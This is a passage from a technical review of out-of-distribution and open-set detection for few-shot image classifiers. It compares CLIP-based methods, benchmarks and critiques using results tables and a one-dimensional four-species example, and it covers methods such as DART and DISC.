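The example of four species on a line shows what the image part adds. Suppose the user has labelled one specimen at −6 and one at −2, and $\theta$ is 2. Using the image part alone, the labelled specimen at −2 scores 1.41, the unknown species at 2 and 6 score 0.54 and 0.50, and the broken instrument's reading of −20 scores 0.50. The score therefore separates the labelled specimen from the other three readings, which softmax over plain distances could not do. A reading of −4 also scores 0.50, because it is equally close to both known classes.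 This ambiguity matters less with 1,000 classes, since some class will always be far away.

In the full method, the labelled images have much less influence on the variance. Squaring the weights gives 0.0225 for images and 0.7225 for text, so a given variance counts about 32 times as much if it comes from the class name.

Fitting each class separately saves memory. With sixteen examples for each of 1,000 classes, the image matrices have 256,000 entries in total, compared with 256 million for one matrix covering all 16,000 images.

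### Results on other datasets

The table gives AUROC, multiplied by 100, for the test with 1,000 ImageNet classes. The last column is the share of unknown images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. All methods use the same size of CLIP encoder. The averages are recalculated from the results on the four datasets because some of the printed averages, including those for AMCN, don't match them.

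| Method | Examples per class | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Unknown accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 90.8 | 42.8 |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 83.6 | 90.8 | 35.6 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 33.4 |
| AMCN | 1 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 89.9 | 93.4 | 28.5 |
| AMCN | 8 | 96.9 | **95.9** | **94.0** | **93.4** | **95.0** | **28.0** |
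| GP-Adapter | 16 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 | 36.0 |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp prompts | 16 | **97.2** | 93.6 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 30.2 |

CLIP achieves most of its performance without any labelled images. It reaches 90.8 with class names alone, and GP-Adapter raises that by only 1.4 points with 16,000 labelled images. With one, two or four examples per class, GP-Adapter does about as well as MCM, and it consistently outperforms MCM only at eight. AMCN improves more with a single example per class, but some of that gain may come from the borrowed names it also uses.

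GP-Adapter's default settings gave the highest AUROC in Saito and colleagues' tests on these same four datasets, so a user with no unknown images to test with might choose less suitable settings. The number of known classes makes a larger difference. GP-Adapter accepted 36% of unknown images with 1,000 ImageNet classes, but only 17% with 100.

### Results on closer unknowns

There are no published near-OOD results for AMCN or GP-Adapter, but similar methods do much worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. With sixteen examples per class, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 92.1 for LoCoOp on far-OOD images and 81.0 on near-OOD ones. Their own addition, FoBoR, suppresses background patches more strongly when they influence the image's overall features, and discourages reliance on parts of an object that resemble another class, such as a husky's wolf-like ears. Combined with the best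 existing method they tested, it reached 93.0 on far-OOD images and 82.0 on near-OOD ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, this combination accepted 29% of far-OOD images and 55% of near-OOD ones.

Part of the reason may be that LoCoOp uses background regions of its training images as examples of unknown inputs. Training on the grass behind a dog can make a prompt ignore grass, but it helps little in detecting a dog whose breed isn't among the listed classes.

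Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested MCM, NegLabel and COOkeD on classes held out from the same dataset. NegLabel adds words from the dictionary database WordNet that are as unlike the known class names as possible. COOkeD, which needs a full training set, averages the class probabilities from CLIP, from a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features and from an ordinary image classifier. Each cell of the table gives AUROC, multiplied by 100, for near-OOD and then far-OOD.

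| Known classes | MCM | NegLabel | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 textures | 61.8 / 86.9 | 55.0 / 90.7 | **79.4** / **97.9** |
| 19 land types | 71.9 / 86.8 | 65.9 / 98.5 | **92.5** / **99.3** |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 68.9 / 91.3 | 73.2 / **94.7** | **76.3** / 93.5 |

The extra words help with images from other datasets but make it harder to detect held-out textures and land types, probably because a word chosen for being unlike every known texture is unlikely to describe another texture. COOkeD's results show that training on the user's own kind of image still helps when that kind is less familiar to CLIP.

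Broad pretraining helps a model recognize known classes when their images change. When the ImageNet test set included corrupted, restyled and harder images of known classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% to 59%, while an ordinary ResNet-18's fell from 69% to 49%. CLIP also became worse at detecting unknown classes. Its AUROC against the NINCO images fell from 75.1 to 66.2, which means that more of the altered known images were hard to tell from unknown ones.

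### When the missing names are unavailable

Adding the true names of the unknown classes as prompts works well on small-image benchmarks, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that knowing all of them can be an unfair advantage. A user may legitimately know some of them. For example, a biologist could have a checklist of every moth recorded in a region but photographs of only a few, though the checklist would not include undiscovered species.

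In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when CLIP is adapted to an image collection and some of the collection's class names are missing. The images have no labels, so ordinary methods use CLIP to predict a label for each one and then learn prompts from the most confident predictions. If "Labrador" is missing from the list of names, images of Labradors can become training examples for Newfoundlands. On the line, unknown specimens moved a prototype away from its class in much the same way.

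This was tested on eight datasets, including birds, cars and textures. The test restored all the class names at the end, so it measures whether the adapted model can still name the omitted classes, not whether it can reject them. With 40% of the names missing during adaptation, average accuracy over all classes was 54.8% for CLIP without adaptation and 48.6% for GRIP, a method that repeatedly guesses labels. On birds, GRIP lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 39.5%. A method that filtered out images that seemed to belong to omitted classes averaged 51.9%, still below unadapted CLIP. Adding similar words from WordNet gave 52.5%.

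Qin and colleagues' own method creates substitutes for the missing names. It trains a small network to turn an image's features into seven made-up word vectors, which CLIP's text encoder can process like a class name. It applies this network to every image, groups the resulting text features into twice as many clusters as there are named classes, and drops the smallest clusters. The remaining clusters serve as extra classes while the method learns its prompts. Average accuracy rose to 57.1%.

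On the four datasets where the researchers checked this, clusters that came from images of omitted classes covered between 74% and 89% of those classes, averaged over different shares of missing names. These clusters might also be useful as "unknown" options for rejection, but that would need a separate test. The method requires a collection of images that already includes the missing classes, which a user who receives one photograph at a time doesn't have.

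### Concepts the models still fail to recognise

A name can help only if the model connects it with the right images. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested this for 37 image-text models with OODConceptBench, whose full set pairs 30,752 images with 553 short phrases. The benchmark has no known classes in the few-shot sense. An image counts as recognised if its similarity to its own phrase exceeds a threshold set separately for each model.

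The threshold is based on 2,000 images from four ordinary datasets. When each image's highest similarity to any of the 553 phrases is ranked in ascending order, the threshold is the 1,901st value, so about 5% of such images exceed it for at least one phrase. The harder subset contains the 14,285 images with low similarity to their phrases according to one early CLIP model. The table gives the average percentage recognised.

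| Type of concept | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| Affected by change over time | 42.9 | 30.9 |
| Fine-grained or texture | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| Unusual environment | 67.5 | 42.6 |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 67.5 | 47.2 |
| Culturally specific | 69.9 | 38.9 |
| Text that conflicts with the image | 79.0 | 53.5 |
| Synthetic or fictional | 84.1 | 68.9 |

The low figures for fine-grained concepts and textures matter most to someone sorting similar species. The best model recognised only 80% of the full set and 60% of the harder set.

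Some of these failures may come from mislabeled images. Luo and colleagues collected images by web search and image generation, then manually removed unusable files but kept the phrases already assigned to the rest. An image that doesn't show what its phrase describes will usually have a low similarity to it, so the harder subset probably contains more mislabeled images. The similarity threshold also doesn't test whether the correct name scores highest. An image could match "Labrador" better than any other breed and still fall below the threshold.

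Newer models were not always better. Average recognition on the full set fell from 73.6% for models released in 2022 to 62.9% for those from 2023, though the 2023 average would be about 70% without two very weak models. The 2025 group averaged 72.5% and includes four versions of SigLIP2. All 37 models are image-text encoders from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the large multimodal assistants now in use would do.

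On this benchmark, a detector's result also depends heavily on the known images in the comparison. A detector based on one CLIP model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 when the known images were photographs of pets, but only 0.40 when they were from CIFAR-100. The unknown images were the full set both times, and their scores were the same. CIFAR-100's photographs are tiny and blurred, which probably lowered the model's confidence in the known classes.

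## Whether unknown classes and shifted inputs need different detectors

Most of the detectors in the earlier cases rely on distance in an encoder's feature space or on a classifier's confidence in its labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li and colleagues) argues that neither is a sound basis for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and confidence measures how clearly the classifier prefers one known label. An out-of-distribution input can have typical features and still receive a confident label. If this argument is right, separate detectors for new classes and shifted inputs wouldn't be enough, because both could rely on the same weak evidence.

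### Why distance fails

An encoder learns features that separate its training classes, but those features may not separate a new class from the training classes, as with the dogs and cats. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both known and unknown images, and tested it on new images from the same sets. An ordinary detector has no unknown images to learn from, so the oracle's score approximates the best any detector could do with those features.

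The oracle still made mistakes on difficult unknown classes. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong. A linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, so a more flexible one might do better with the same features, and a different encoder certainly could.

Ordinary detectors fall well short of the oracle, partly because they give weight to irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unknown dataset made detection worse on others, so a user can't choose them before knowing what the unknown inputs look like.

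Someone with a few-shot classifier could use the same comparison to decide what to fix. If a linear classifier can separate known specimens from unknown ones that an expert has labeled, the features are adequate and the score needs changing. Otherwise, the encoder needs changing. The comparison needs separate test images, because with 640 features a linear classifier can almost always separate 25 training images perfectly, even with random labels.

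Li and colleagues modelled the features of a ResNet-50 as one Gaussian cluster per class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. At each step, the model fitted the known data less well but got better at detecting unknown ImageNet classes. A user with five examples per class, too few to estimate the covariance, may therefore lose little by using Euclidean distance.

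### Why confidence fails

A classifier can be unsure about an image that clearly belongs to its training data. For example, many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to distinguish such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Classifiers also commonly mistake unknown classes for known ones. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about known images. Across 14 models and three datasets of unknown classes, a maximum-softmax threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of unknown ones on average.

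Li and colleagues found a similar result with text, but it is harder to interpret. Their language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift with no new class. If the model labels the pairs correctly, it should accept them. The result is a failure only if the detector is supposed to flag every change of source.

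Li and colleagues also say in their conclusion that developers must decide whether a model should cope with a shift or detect it. They say many users would prefer a model that copes with noisy images or data from a new hospital.

### What the proposed remedies change

Training a classifier to detect unknown classes can make it less accurate on shifted images of known classes. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about examples of unwanted inputs, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Detection improved on most datasets of unknown classes, though not on handwritten digits. However, accuracy fell by more than 10% on corrupted or differently collected images of the known classes. PEELER and HyperMix also train the classifier to assign equal probabilities to examples that stand in for unknown classes. They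 may have the same drawback, but their tests include no shifted images of known classes.

Adding an "unknown" class worked only when the unknowns used in training resembled the real ones. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training unknowns were cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The "reject" class for eye diseases had the same weakness.

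Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about which classifier is correct given the training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as known examples accumulate, even though unknown inputs are no less likely to appear. In their experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. The objection is weaker with five examples per class, because plenty of uncertainty about the classifier remains. GP-Adapter, for example, relies on that uncertainty.

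Larger models help. Li and colleagues tested twelve models, up to a very large vision transformer trained with DINOv2 on internet images. With that model's features, the oracle still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

In a comparison of 54 models, those that classified ImageNet more accurately were generally better at detecting unknown classes too. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. Detection improved most clearly in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "unknown" classes were taken. Such pretraining helps more with classes the collection covers, such as dog breeds, than with classes it can't cover, such as an undiscovered fungus.

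Li and colleagues want future methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They don't offer such a method, and the four-species example showed that known examples alone aren't enough to estimate it. The critique shows that distance and confidence scores aren't guaranteed to work, but these indirect scores can still work well when the features suit the task. On the bronze dwarfs, the best score accepted fewer than 8% of unknown statues.

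### One problem or two

Kvinge and colleagues argue that OOS detection differs from OOD detection and needs its own methods, because known and unknown classes can differ subtly, examples are few, and the set of known classes can change. Yang and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They treat new classes as the central concern of OOD detection, which they say addresses the same problem as open-set recognition.

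They attribute much of the apparent difference to research habits, such as whether the unknown images come from the same dataset or a different one. Open-set work also discourages extra training data, because its theoretical goal is to limit the risk from unknown inputs without such data, and OOD research covers a wider range of tasks. On this view, the Labrador is an ordinary OOD input, and Kvinge and colleagues are wrong to treat a difference in benchmarks as evidence of two separate problems.

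Part of the dispute is over the definition of OOD. Kvinge and colleagues define it by the source of the data, and Yang and colleagues define it mainly by the labels. Yang and colleagues' survey also offers a broader definition, under which an input is OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. That definition would include both the Labrador and the digit.

The disagreement about methods is more substantial, and the evidence is mixed. Distance to the nearest known class can be used to detect both unknown classes and shifted inputs, so OOS detection doesn't need entirely separate tools. But a developer who uses one score for both has to test it on each, as the results of MDSEns on new scanners and new moths showed.

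A similar argument concerns whether the name "out-of-support" adds anything to "few-shot open-set recognition". The case against the newer name is that Liu and colleagues had already defined the task when they introduced PEELER in 2020. A second name makes related work harder to find, and "out-of-support" already has another meaning in probability theory.

The best argument for the term "out-of-support" (OOS) is its precision. It covers only inputs from the same source as the labelled examples, so it includes the Labrador but not the digit, whereas both could be unknown inputs in open-set recognition. It also avoids an ambiguity in the word "unseen". Liu and colleagues define open-set recognition by classes unseen during training, but a few-shot encoder may have trained on none of the test classes, or on all of them. A query is OOS because its class is missing from the support set, whatever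 the encoder has learned. The term is useful for describing test data, but having a separate term doesn't mean that OOS inputs need a new kind of detector.

### Shifted images that a classifier should reject

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that it is unsafe in medicine for a detector to reject only new classes and leave the classifier to handle covariate shift. Some shifts hide or distort the evidence a diagnosis depends on, so the image no longer supports a reliable diagnosis even though the possible diagnoses are the same. A correct label would then be a coincidence, and they say the system should still reject the image.

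Their main example is a classifier that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. They trained it on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested it on photographs that had them. Its accuracy was 20 points lower with purple ink and 9 points lower with black ink.

These figures show that the classifier was unreliable on marked skin, but not that diagnosis had become impossible. If the lesion is still visible, training on inked photographs might solve the problem, but no training could recover a lesion that the ink covers. Doctors may also mark the lesions that worry them most, so the inked photographs may contain harder cases. Whichever explanation is right, rejecting these photographs is sensible until someone retrains the classifier.

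Most of the 40 detectors found red ink marks more easily than black or green ones, even though red is closer to the colour of the lesion. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 77 on red ink and 64 on the other colours. Across the ink and colour-chart tests, performance on colours unlike the lesion dropped by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for those based on the classifier's confidence.

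The ink result is weak evidence on its own because only 22 photographs had purely red ink. The colour-chart comparison had over 900 photographs in each group, but the gap for Mahalanobis distance was only 1.3 points. The gap grew to 2.3 points when Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally, which rules out other differences between the photographs as the cause. The figures are also optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose each detector's settings separately for each type of mark.

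An experiment with chest X-rays gives better evidence about the cause. Researchers trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect. The task a network has learned therefore affects which foreign marks can be detected from its features, much as Li and colleagues argue for new classes.

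Anthony and colleagues traced the effect to directions in which the features of known images vary a lot. Colour differences tend to lie along these directions, which Mahalanobis distance weights lightly. The researchers used the colour charts to identify the five most colour-sensitive directions, and removing them narrowed the gap on ink for several detectors. But a user has to know which kind of mark to expect before removing any directions, and choosing features for a particular unknown class has the same limitation.

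### One score cannot identify the cause

Even if a detector catches both new classes and shifted images, the user must still decide what to do with them. A new species should go to an expert, while an inked lesion may only need another photograph. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single score can't always guide this choice. If different inputs can have the same score, different data sources can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

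In the example of four species on a line, distance to the nearest prototype cannot always distinguish an unknown species from a shifted input. With prototypes at −6 and −2, a reading of 2 from an unknown species is 4 from the nearest prototype. A reading of −10, which could come from the species at −6 after the instrument had drifted by −4, is also 4 from the nearest prototype, though the raw readings are far apart.

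Jaziri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of foreign input: butterflies, handwritten digits, mirrored images, images with blacked-out pixels, and images altered to fool a classifier. Mahalanobis distance detected them with an average AUROC of 0.84. But a small network trained on labelled examples of each kind, with this score as its only input, identified the kind correctly 50% of the time.

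The paper's own method, DISC, uses a diffusion model to remove different amounts of added noise from an image, then compares the noisy and cleaned versions on several measures, including pixel differences, structure and texture. With these measures, the small network was right 71% of the time. Combining the scores of ten ordinary detectors also gave 71%, so the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from having several measures and didn't require a diffusion model. With ImageNet as the known data and different foreign inputs, DISC reached 62% and the combined scores only 34%.

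A biologist with five labelled slides per species probably won't have labelled examples of every possible shift. DISC's accuracy was 51% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet when Jaziri and colleagues grouped the inputs without such labels. It would often be simpler to run a control specimen, as in the four-species example.

### When new classes and a shift arrive together

When unknown classes and shifted inputs occur together, Yang and colleagues want a system to reject the new classes and still recognise the known ones. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a method called DART in this situation. Known and unknown images arrive in mixed batches, and the same change affects both, as when fog covers every vehicle on a road. The study isn't few-shot, because its main classifier learned 1,000 ImageNet classes from a full training set, although DART itself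 needs no training images once the classifier is in use.

A Prototypical Network has one prototype per class, but DART has one for all known images and another for all unknown ones. If $p_I$ is the known prototype and $p_O$ the unknown one, a query with features $z$ gets the score

$$s(z) = \frac{\lVert z-p_O\rVert}{\lVert z-p_I\rVert+\lVert z-p_O\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the query is much closer to the known prototype. For the first batch, DART divides the images into two groups by their maximum softmax probability and averages each group to get the prototypes. For each later batch, it scores the images with the current prototypes, divides them again, drops those far from their group's prototype, and moves both prototypes towards the new averages. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because noise and blur damage different layers.

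On the line, the prototypes should be at −4 for the two known species and 4 for the two unknown ones, with a boundary at 0. After a drift of +3, they move to −1 and 7, and the boundary moves to 3. DART would then wrongly reject 1.1% of known specimens and accept 1.1% of unknown ones, the same as before the drift. The fixed distance rule would reject 42% of the known specimens.

Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at full strength to both known and unknown images. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over five unknown datasets except where a single dataset is listed. The last column is the percentage of corrupted unknown images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of corrupted known ones.

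| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images | Corrupted ImageNet-O | Corrupted Textures | Unknown accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 86.9 | 72.8 | 62.2 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| ODIN | 81.9 | 80.0 | 59.9 | 83.9 | 59.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.9 | 37.8 | 53.7 | 50.4 | 95.6 |
| ViM | 87.6 | 30.3 | 54.0 | 29.3 | 97.3 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.6 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 26.4 | 97.8 |
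| OODD | 86.9 | 73.7 | 65.8 | 80.2 | 67.6 |
| DART | **96.1** | **89.1** | **66.6** | **99.4** | **19.2** |

DART beats ODIN, the next best detector on corrupted images, by 9.0 points. Several detectors that compare queries with the original training data fall to about 50 or much lower. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 26, which means it usually ranked corrupted known images as more foreign than corrupted unknown ones. A drift of −8 would cause the same reversal on the line, because it would move the two unknown species to exactly where the known ones had been.

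Most of DART's advantage comes from unknown images in other collections, such as textures and scenes. ImageNet-O is the closest of the five to an OOS test because its images show classes outside the usual 1,000. On ImageNet-O, DART accepts 69% of unknown images and is less than one point ahead of OODD, which also learns from incoming images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, OODD has a higher AUROC than DART under corruption, 83.6 against 77.7.

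A likely reason is that DART represents all the unknown images with a single average. If a user had labelled classes −2 and 2 on the line, leaving −6 and 6 unknown, the known and unknown averages should both be at 0, and the score couldn't separate the groups. With more features the groups can remain separate, but the margin shrinks as classes are added. Suppose every class centre is one unit from the origin and at right angles to the others. With five known and five unknown classes, the squared distance from a known class centre is 0.8 to the known average and 1.2 to the unknown average. With 50 of each, the squared distances are 0.98 and 1.02.

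DART should therefore work best when the unknown images resemble each other. Lee and colleagues expect such similarity in practice, since a car's camera may see an unfamiliar vehicle but won't see a medical scan. In tests that mixed two unknown datasets, DART's AUROC stayed above 91, but it fell to 68.1 when all five were mixed. An archive with dozens of unlabelled species could be closer to the five-dataset case.

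DART also depends on a reasonable initial guess about which inputs are known. On the line, softmax confidence is lowest between the two known prototypes, so DART would find the right groups but label the unknown species as known. Its routine for swapping reversed prototypes also relies on softmax confidence, so it wouldn't correct the mistake. A few-shot user could instead label the group nearer the support examples as known, which would work on the line for a drift of +3, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this. In their main tests, half the images in each batch were unknown. They warn that batches with very unequal numbers of known and unknown images can distort the prototypes, though with careful initialization DART still worked when only 1% were unknown.

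Separating known from unknown specimens doesn't correct the labels the classifier gives to the known ones. After a drift of +3, DART would accept nearly all of class −6, but the original classifier would still label 84% of those specimens as class −2. In this one-dimensional example, Transported Prototypes would correct those labels if DART first removed the unknown species.
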